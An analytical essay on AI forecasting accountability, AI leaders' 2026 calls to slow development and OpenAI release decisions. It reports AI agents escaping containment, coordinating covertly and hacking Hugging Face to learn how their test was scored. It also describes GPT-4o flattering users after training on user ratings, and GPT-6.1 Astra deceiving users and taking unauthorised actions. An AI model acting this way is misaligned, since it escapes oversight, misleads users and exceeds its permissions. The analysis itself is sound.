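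Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* gives a clearer result from a natural experiment. When the data company Thomson Reuters began supplying some analysts' research without their names, those analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who were still named. The effect was larger for analysts whom readers could not easily identify by other means. Lin concludes that anonymous analysts faced less pressure from their firms to please clients. Their employers presumably still knew who had written what, so the forecasts probably improved because the companies being forecast could no longer tell which analysts to thank or punish.

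The two results on analysts are consistent. Greater visibility made forecasts more optimistic and less accurate, and reduced visibility did the opposite. An AI company could apply this by collecting risk estimates from its staff under code numbers before anyone discusses a release. Unlike full anonymity, code numbers would still let the company track each forecaster's record. They would work less well in a team of six, where everyone can guess who wrote an alarming estimate.

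### A tournament with three kinds of accountability

If unaccountable forecasters take less care, as Croushore worries, what should they be accountable for? A research team compared the options while competing in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Its experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 with 1,850 forecasters. They answered 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and could update their answers until each question closed.

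The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance also gives a 25% chance that it won't happen. If the event occurs, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If the event does not occur, the same forecast scores 1.125.

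Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and says 75% can expect an average score of 0.375 over many such questions. Claiming certainty would score a perfect 0 three times in four and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. Saying 50% would also average 0.5. Forecasters therefore can't improve their expected score by changing a forecast to flatter an audience or stand out from it.

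The researchers randomly assigned people to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. The outcome group was accountable for its Brier scores, the process group for a separate score of its methods, and the hybrid group for both equally. All three groups first took a 90-minute course on good practice, which included checking how often similar events had happened before.

Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the course material. So this was a serious version of process accountability, with more evidence behind it than most companies have for their procedures.

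The table shows each group's results. The Brier scores are for the average of the group's forecasts, and lower is better.

| Accountability | Brier score | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| None (not randomly assigned) | 0.41 | Not reported |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, but the advantage was small. It was roughly the difference between always putting 63% on the right answer to a two-answer question (a score of about 0.28) and always putting 59% on it (about 0.33). The gap was even smaller among individuals, and those under hybrid accountability did about as well as those under outcome accountability.

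The gap also took time to appear, so a laboratory experiment lasting an afternoon would have missed it. Individuals under process accountability were about as accurate as those under outcome accountability on early questions, but less accurate on later ones. Process accountability showed no clear early benefit, although the researchers had thought it might help at first by steering beginners away from common errors.

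The group without accountability did much worse, but that result deserves little weight. Its members came to the tournament through press coverage, so they may have been less committed. They also faced fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform and had no training. The lack of training probably matters less, because trained and untrained forecasters under outcome accountability had nearly identical scores.

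Process accountability came last, even though in all three groups the people who reported using the course's guidelines more were also more accurate. Perhaps people who follow good practice unprompted are also careful in other ways, while rewarding people for following it increases their effort but not their care. The researchers suggest that people who monitor their own procedure become self-conscious and stop looking for better methods. The result seems to conflict with Lerner and Tetlock's advice that an audience should care more about how people reach a judgment than about the judgment itself. But unlike most participants in the laboratory studies, these forecasters knew which procedures the evaluator approved of.

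Process accountability spread knowledge better than outcome accountability. Forecasters in the process group wrote explanations that persuaded readers more often, and 85% of revisions made the reader more accurate, whichever group the explanation came from. A thousand readings would therefore have produced about 90 improved forecasts with explanations from the process group and about 70 with explanations from the outcome group. But when readers were persuaded, explanations from the process group did not improve their forecasts by a larger amount. A well-argued safety report may therefore be worth circulating more widely than a bare number, even if readers have no more reason to trust it.

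The hybrid system looks best for an AI company, because it lost little accuracy and kept most of the gain in persuasiveness. The company would need questions that resolve soon and often. It could ask staff how likely outsiders are to defeat a new safeguard within 30 days, or whether the next model will pass a certain test of hacking ability, then score the answers and have colleagues rate the reasons given for them. After a few months, the company would know whose estimates deserve weight in a release decision, at least on similar questions.

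### The record of AI forecasts

AI leaders have made many public predictions about their own technology, and the dates for some of these have now passed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

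Forecasts that underestimated AI missed by large margins. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

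Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and fairly close on several other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error is worrying because hacking is one of the abilities that safety reviews are meant to catch.

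How accurate company leaders appear depends on how their forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks "the loudest public predictions about AI" as hits or misses. By August 2026 it had settled five, and four were misses, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd's method treats it as a small error. Todd's method is more useful for planning ahead, although the Ledger is right that leaders' dates have tended to be too early.

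Leaders may have done well because they had seen models months before release. They may also have had a bias that happened to match events. Investors and recruits like to hear that progress will be fast, and a leader who always says so will look accurate whenever it is. Tetlock's boomsters might also have looked accurate if someone had scored them only during a boom. The many tests in Todd's comparison all rose together, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

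### Why this does not test risk estimates

Todd's comparison covers predictions of AI's capabilities and revenue, but not of its harms. A leader could correctly predict that next spring's model will be able to break into hospital computers and still be badly wrong about whether anyone will use it that way, whether the company's safeguards will hold and how many patients would suffer. Investors also like to hear that a model will be powerful but seldom that it will be dangerous, so a leader who is nearly accurate about capabilities might still understate risks.

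Capability forecasts matter for safety because a company that expects slow progress will prepare its safeguards too late. Over these 18 months, most outside forecasters would have been worse guides to the pace of progress than the leaders themselves. The forecasters' record on capabilities is weak evidence of whether they would also have underestimated the harm.

Scoring works badly for catastrophes that have never occurred. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year. There is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one, and in that case a forecaster who says "zero" every year gets a perfect score and beats a colleague who honestly says 1%. The honest forecast still has the better expected score, but only by 0.0002 a year. For the forecaster who believed 75%, claiming certainty worsened the expected score by 0.125, or 625 times as much. Even mild pressure from an employer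 or an investor could easily outweigh an incentive of 0.0002.

Other scoring rules penalize false certainty more heavily. A logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who called an event impossible and was wrong, so it would deter forecasters from saying "zero". But the penalty arrives only after the catastrophe, when responding to it matters more than improving the forecasters.

Companies could instead score estimates of small incidents, which would expose a leader who consistently underestimates their risk. But someone still has to judge how likely a small incident is to become a disaster, and nobody can score that judgment. A leader under pressure could estimate small incidents carefully and still be optimistic about how likely they are to escalate.

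Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and cost far less than a team of superforecasters. Before each release, a board could get an outside estimate from a system with no career to protect, though it should avoid one its own company built. Forecasters don't yet know how far this success extends to unusual questions, including conditional ones such as how much a particular release would change the chance of a disaster.

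## September 2026: four AI leaders endorse slowing down in one day

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. Evidence of danger had accumulated over the summer, but the endorsements also came four days after a resignation that set off a huge public outcry. Nobody can score an AI leader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but outsiders can check whether the leader's words and actions changed with the evidence or with the audience.

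### A break-in, a letter and a resignation

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post by prominent critics of the AI companies, gives a timeline of the summer. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, were active on the internet by June, and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test they were taking was scored. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI's first announcements had made the incident sound much milder.

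Some leaders were already asking for a way to slow down. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

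On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. One of his reasons was that OpenAI checks its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and its tests indicated that this method was becoming less reliable.

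Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer and had not worked on alignment.

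The first post, by Coxon, had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post reached 6 million, and Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because senior colleagues confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026).

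Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, puts more weight on the state of public opinion. The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution to a famous mathematical problem had already made people outside the industry nervous. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, though Lambert doubts anyone expected such a response.

These explanations are compatible, and both make the episode harder to interpret. If paddo is right, the outcry was partly a response to real information about what senior researchers believe. If Lambert is right, pressure had been growing for months, so there is no calm period to compare September with. Fortune (2026) reports that opinion had turned against new data centres in February and March. Some technology leaders privately feared a political crisis lasting into 2028.

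### Nine hours on a Saturday

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of the endorsements. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

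In the essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators continuing access to the company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said this would need government help because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment.

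He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. "Pacing" is vague enough that people with different plans can all endorse it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not fitting a giant rocket engine to the car. Berkowitz wondered whether the four leaders would agree on what "slow" means.

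Some of the four leaders may have endorsed slowing down because others had, so their endorsements that day can't be counted as four independent judgments. Musk gave no reasons in his three-word endorsement. paddo describes the essay's launch as coordinated, and if the leaders talked beforehand, the order of their posts is weak evidence of who followed whom.

OpenAI's view has more independent support. Pachocki had published his essay six days earlier. Altman had also told Fortune on the Friday, before Amodei's essay came out, that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

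None of the three endorsements, as Berkowitz quotes them, included an estimate of the danger. These leaders publicly changed their position on speed, which depends on the risk, what would be lost by slowing down, and whether rivals would slow down too.

### What the four had said before

Most of the four leaders had been warning about AI for years, so calling the technology dangerous in September 2026 was not new. Geudens (2026) recalls in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* that hundreds of people in the field signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among the signatories.

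Musk had already called for a slowdown in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Berkowitz nonetheless writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls before his 2026 endorsement. Signing the letter did not stop Musk from launching his own AI company the same year.

Altman's record fits conformity better. In May 2023, when worry about AI was high in Washington, he told a Senate committee that the technology could go badly wrong and suggested that a new agency license the most capable models. In May 2025, before a committee whose chairman wanted light regulation, he said that requiring government approval in advance would be disastrous. By September 2026, with Congress alarmed again, he favoured pacing. AI became more capable throughout this period, so its abilities alone would not explain why he wanted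 less regulation in 2025. But Chinese companies had become stronger competitors by then, so any restriction that applied only to American companies would have put them at a greater disadvantage. Altman could have changed his position for that reason and still thought AI just as dangerous.

There is less evidence about Hassabis. Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google who signed the July letter, wrote beside her signature that he had publicly supported the ability to slow down. His September statement seems to have gone only slightly further.

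Amodei's position changed the most. He did not sign the 2023 pause letter. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview before the events of 2026, he said stopping was impossible because of geopolitical adversaries and opposing financial interests worth trillions of dollars, although he was open to safety measures that would slow AI "a little bit". On 26 January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), in which he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down together, authoritarian countries would keep going. Less than eight months later, he wrote that companies must slow down.

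He gave two reasons for the change, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and both concern how dangerous AI is. His objection in January had been that a slowdown would not work. A greater danger can justify trying something that will probably fail, so he was not being inconsistent. He also partly kept the objection, writing in the September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. The sudden alarm of voters, politicians and rival companies would explain why a slowdown had come to seem more achievable, which his stated reasons do not.

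### Five explanations

The table lists five possible reasons for the endorsements and what we would expect to see if each were the main one. More than one may apply, and the reasons may differ between leaders.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | Leaders' views move before the outcry and stay changed after it fades |
| Conformity to public fear | Views move after the outcry and drift back as the public loses interest |
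| Heading off regulation | Leaders propose mild rules and lose interest after the November midterm elections |
| Pressure from staff | Leaders with the most outspoken employees move first and furthest |
| Caution became cheaper | Leaders move soon after one another and do little unless rivals do the same |

The timing favours new evidence as the explanation, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the July letter, OpenAI's August announcement on pacing and Pachocki's essay all came before the resignation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, said that week that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. It also reported that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. He spoke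 during the outcry, so his statement is weaker evidence for this explanation than the three earlier ones.

The evidence can be read in other ways, however. Lambert thinks AI will speed up its own development less than AI companies claim, because people and organisations will remain bottlenecks. He considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes the risk of AI-caused disasters seriously. He also thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with outside opinion and work with "a religious energy". If so, these leaders' most influential audience may be their own colleagues. Senior staff may then worry more, as Marks observed, either because they know more or because they have spent longer among people who share the fear.

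Conforming to public opinion might have made leaders' statements more honest. Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to The Washington Times (2026). Suppose a leader privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, thinks the public puts it at 4%, and gives honesty and agreement equal weight. By the formula for public statements, the leader would say 12%. If an outcry raises the public's figure to 16%, the leader would say 18%, which is closer to the leader's private estimate.

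The best way to check Coxon's claim would be to compare what the same leaders told investors, officials, journalists and staff in the same month. His account is second-hand, and he was trying to change his former employers' behaviour, though Marks and Hubinger broadly supported his account while still employed at Anthropic. The claim also fits Amodei poorly, since he had published a 20,000-word warning in January, but it may be truer of leaders who had said less.

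Legislators had given the companies reason to act. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal even before Coxon resigned, and after the resignation other legislators begged the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session. The midterms were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But if avoiding regulation had been the only aim, Amodei would have had little reason to ask governments to force his competitors to accept outside evaluators. He had also been complaining about slow politics since at least June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

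Staff pressure could explain the statements by the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees had signed the July letter and several had publicly supported Coxon. It explains Musk's statement less well, because he endorsed the essay within an hour and SiliconANGLE does not mention xAI among the signatories' main employers. Meta's chief scientist also signed the letter, but Berkowitz does not list Meta's chief executive among those who spoke on 12 September.

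Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported three days before the essay that executives believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint. David Krueger, an AI researcher, had similarly told Canadian parliamentarians before the outcry that chief executives wanted something to defuse the race but generally did not believe it was possible, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

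Four leaders might each be willing to slow down if the other three did, but none will if each thinks the others would refuse. A public statement can change this if it lets everyone know that the others are willing, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the July letter. If the four leaders were in this position, Coxon's resignation could have led to all four endorsements without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. That would also explain why the endorsements came so close together. But a statement of willingness is easy to make, and each leader could still wait for someone else to slow down first.

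How much the outcry mattered depends on what Amodei would have published that Saturday if Coxon had stayed in his job. The closest comparison is Pachocki's essay. He had similar evidence and a similar position, and he called for voluntary slowdowns before the outcry began. He had other audiences, since METR had just published an embarrassing report about his company, but it seems likely that Amodei too would have argued for slowing down at some point that autumn. The outcry probably affected when he did so and how readily the others agreed. There is too little evidence to draw even these tentative conclusions about Musk and Hassabis.

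### Sacks, Karpf and the charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, was among those who argued that slowing down would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would prove that the whole thing was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competition.

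On China, Amodei had already largely conceded the point by limiting any slowdown to the size of the American lead. The policy therefore depends on an estimate of that lead, which is open to pressure. Leaders can claim a small lead to justify continuing or a large one to justify slowing down.

The dare isn't a good test of sincerity. A leader who believes that AI could be catastrophic may still refuse to slow down alone if a less careful company would take the lead. Frontier companies usually defend themselves with this argument, which Coxon had attacked in his posts. He wrote that Anthropic believes nobody else will act responsibly, so it must build the technology itself. The argument is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, so a leader under commercial pressure has reason to accept it too easily. But if sincere and insincere leaders would both refuse the dare, we can't tell from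 a refusal whether a leader is sincere.

Karpf objected that Anthropic was already ahead, so an industry-wide limit on progress could preserve the existing ranking. paddo makes a related complaint, that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon and remained in charge. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but proposed that the companies carry on at a more careful pace.

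One reply to Karpf is that if slowing down mainly helped Anthropic, its rivals should have objected, yet they endorsed the idea within hours. But they may have expected a limit to fall hardest on the leader, or thought an endorsement would commit them to nothing. Self-interest can therefore explain both Amodei's proposal and his rivals' support, which makes that explanation hard to test from statements alone. Anthropic's own actions would be a clearer test, because a company trying to protect its lead should want everyone to slow down together but avoid slowing down alone.

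Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He acknowledged that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thought the company's record justified the strategy, because it had often given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself. He also argues that a chief executive in Amodei's position has to believe that careful work can make the risk acceptably small, since nothing else would justify building the technology. If so, this belief deserves more suspicion than Amodei's warnings do, because his job depends on it.

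### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI's postponed stock market listing looks costly. Berkowitz says it dashed hopes for a blockbuster sale, and *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported it alongside the two chief executives' calls for restraint. Altman said that the company could do its safety work better in private hands. This is plausible, since a listed company answers to a large new audience that cares about quarterly results. But listed companies also have to disclose more, so staying private protects OpenAI from scrutiny that might be useful.

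The postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to slow down. It did not itself delay any model, and a month of panic about AI might have been a poor time to sell shares anyway. OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve a model that had done badly in safety tests is more directly relevant to the pace of development.

Anthropic's main action came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and adopted a trial waiting period before using new models in its own capabilities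 research.

No law required this step, so it was the kind Sacks had demanded. It also came almost four weeks after the midterms, which counts against his suggestion of an election-season stunt. In the same essay, Amodei asked for federal legislation that would set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulators would be unlikely to take these positions, although it may ask legislators for something different in private. The delay also counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic only wanted to protect its lead, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

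It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up with its six-week delay. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors do not have to wait.

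The estimate affects how much we can infer about Amodei's motives. Suppose we start out thinking a chief executive is equally likely to be convinced of the danger or mostly concerned with appearances. A convinced executive would order such a delay 60% of the time. If the delay requires a large sacrifice, one concerned with appearances might order it only 20% of the time, so seeing it should raise our confidence that the executive is convinced from 50% to 75%. If it requires almost no sacrifice, an executive concerned with appearances might order it half the time, and our confidence should rise only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a precaution that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of what a leader believes.

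The delay can be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere on nearly the same day. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness in its security, its next model will be safer. Amodei gave this as the purpose of the delay, so a fairer measure would be what the company fixed in that time, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

Little can be concluded from the absence of an incident, because it is equally consistent with a planned response to the summer's evidence and a response to pressure. Amodei may have mentioned it to reassure people that nothing had gone wrong. The public was still worried in the AP-NORC poll in late September, so it is too early to test whether a leader's view lasts after the anger fades.

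Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January, and by then it will know whether its security and alignment work has gone well. If the work is unfinished and the company waits longer, while fewer people are watching and rivals are moving ahead, that would be much stronger evidence of conviction than anything the four leaders wrote in September. A start on schedule would be harder to interpret, unless Anthropic publishes what it set out to fix and whether it succeeded. Dated drafts of Amodei's first essay would also help, because if he was already arguing for a slowdown in August, the outcry cannot have given him the idea.

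## Two OpenAI release decisions, April 2025 and September 2026

On 28 September 2026, sixteen days after Altman endorsed slowing down, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in safety tests. In April 2025, the company had released an update to ChatGPT despite doubts among its own testers, then withdrawn it within days. The decisions are easier to compare because the same company made both, but the public mood, OpenAI's rules and the abilities of its models all changed in the 17 months between them.

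### How user ratings entered training

The 2025 update made GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, receives a score for each and learns to write answers more like the high-scoring ones. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

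An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer scores higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the score, the candid answer gets 7.1 and the flattering one 7.6, so the model learns to flatter even if nobody at the company wants it to.

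### Good numbers and a vague warning

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests checked for it.

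OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the subjective doubts of a few experts. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

User approval had helped train the model, and then it helped persuade the company to release it. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will probably win them in a trial too, so the trial was a poor check for flattery. Suppose half of all updates are sound, and a trial goes well for 80% of sound updates and 30% of flawed ones. A good trial then raises the chance that an update is sound from 50% to 73%. But if the flaw is flattery, the trial may go well 80% of the time anyway, in which case the chance stays at 50% after a good result.

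A vague warning can be useful evidence if testers are rarely uneasy about sound updates. If they feel uneasy about 40% of flawed updates and only 10% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 80%. If they feel uneasy about 30% of sound ones, it raises the chance to only 57%. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision looked at the time.

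The account also leaves open why OpenAI gave user approval so much weight. OpenAI says it treated user reactions as evidence about quality and misread them. But people who like a chatbot also use it more, which gave the company a commercial reason to trust good ratings. Either motive would have led to the same decision.

### Reversal within five days

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

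Laboratory research on drug approval suggests that people held accountable for their decisions hesitate to withdraw a product already in use. OpenAI did not hesitate in this case, probably because the update was days old and users could go back to the version they knew.

Public attention seems to have helped. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the flattery "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. Willison found OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, rather thin, but thought it notable that the company had published one. OpenAI had not planned to announce the update, which it expected to be subtle. Within about a week of the launch, it had published two explanations, and the longer one disclosed the testers' doubts. People had approved of the flattery in individual answers, but it drew criticism once ChatGPT's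 500 million weekly users could compare their experiences.

After the reversal, OpenAI changed its release process. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

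These promises were easy to make in May 2025, while the criticism was fresh. A better test of them would be a model that users would probably enjoy but that did badly on one of the newly listed problems.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra came close to being that test. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed, described the model as better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects.

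GPT-6.1 Astra had two problems, both failures of alignment rather than skill. The first was deception, as the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two problems make each other worse, because a user can often undo an unauthorised action, but only after finding out about it.

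Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful, and an agent that rarely stops to ask questions and always reports success would probably please people in a short trial, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. If so, OpenAI gave up a model that many users would have liked.

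Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), neither the *Journal* nor the *Washington Post* reported a new date. The model that came out in November had a different number.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the height of the bar

OpenAI published results for that model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions.

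| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for release | Good test results; users in a trial liked it | Better at writing and at long tasks | Fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated work |
| Case against | Some expert testers felt it was slightly off | More deception and more unauthorised action than GPT-6 Astra | More unreported obstacles than GPT-6 Astra in two tests |
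| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Shelved | Released |

GPT-6.2 Astra thus seems to no longer have one of its predecessor's faults, but it still has a milder form of the other. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, but both give the user a wrong idea of what the agent did.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but the remarks that newspapers quoted didn't include a score. The two decisions fit a rule that a new model should be roughly as well aligned as the last one. Such a rule would prevent sudden declines in alignment, but it could still let total harm grow. If a new model does ten times as much unsupervised work and oversteps its permissions equally often per task, it will overstep ten times as often in total. To keep total harm constant, a company has to raise its standard as its models become more useful.

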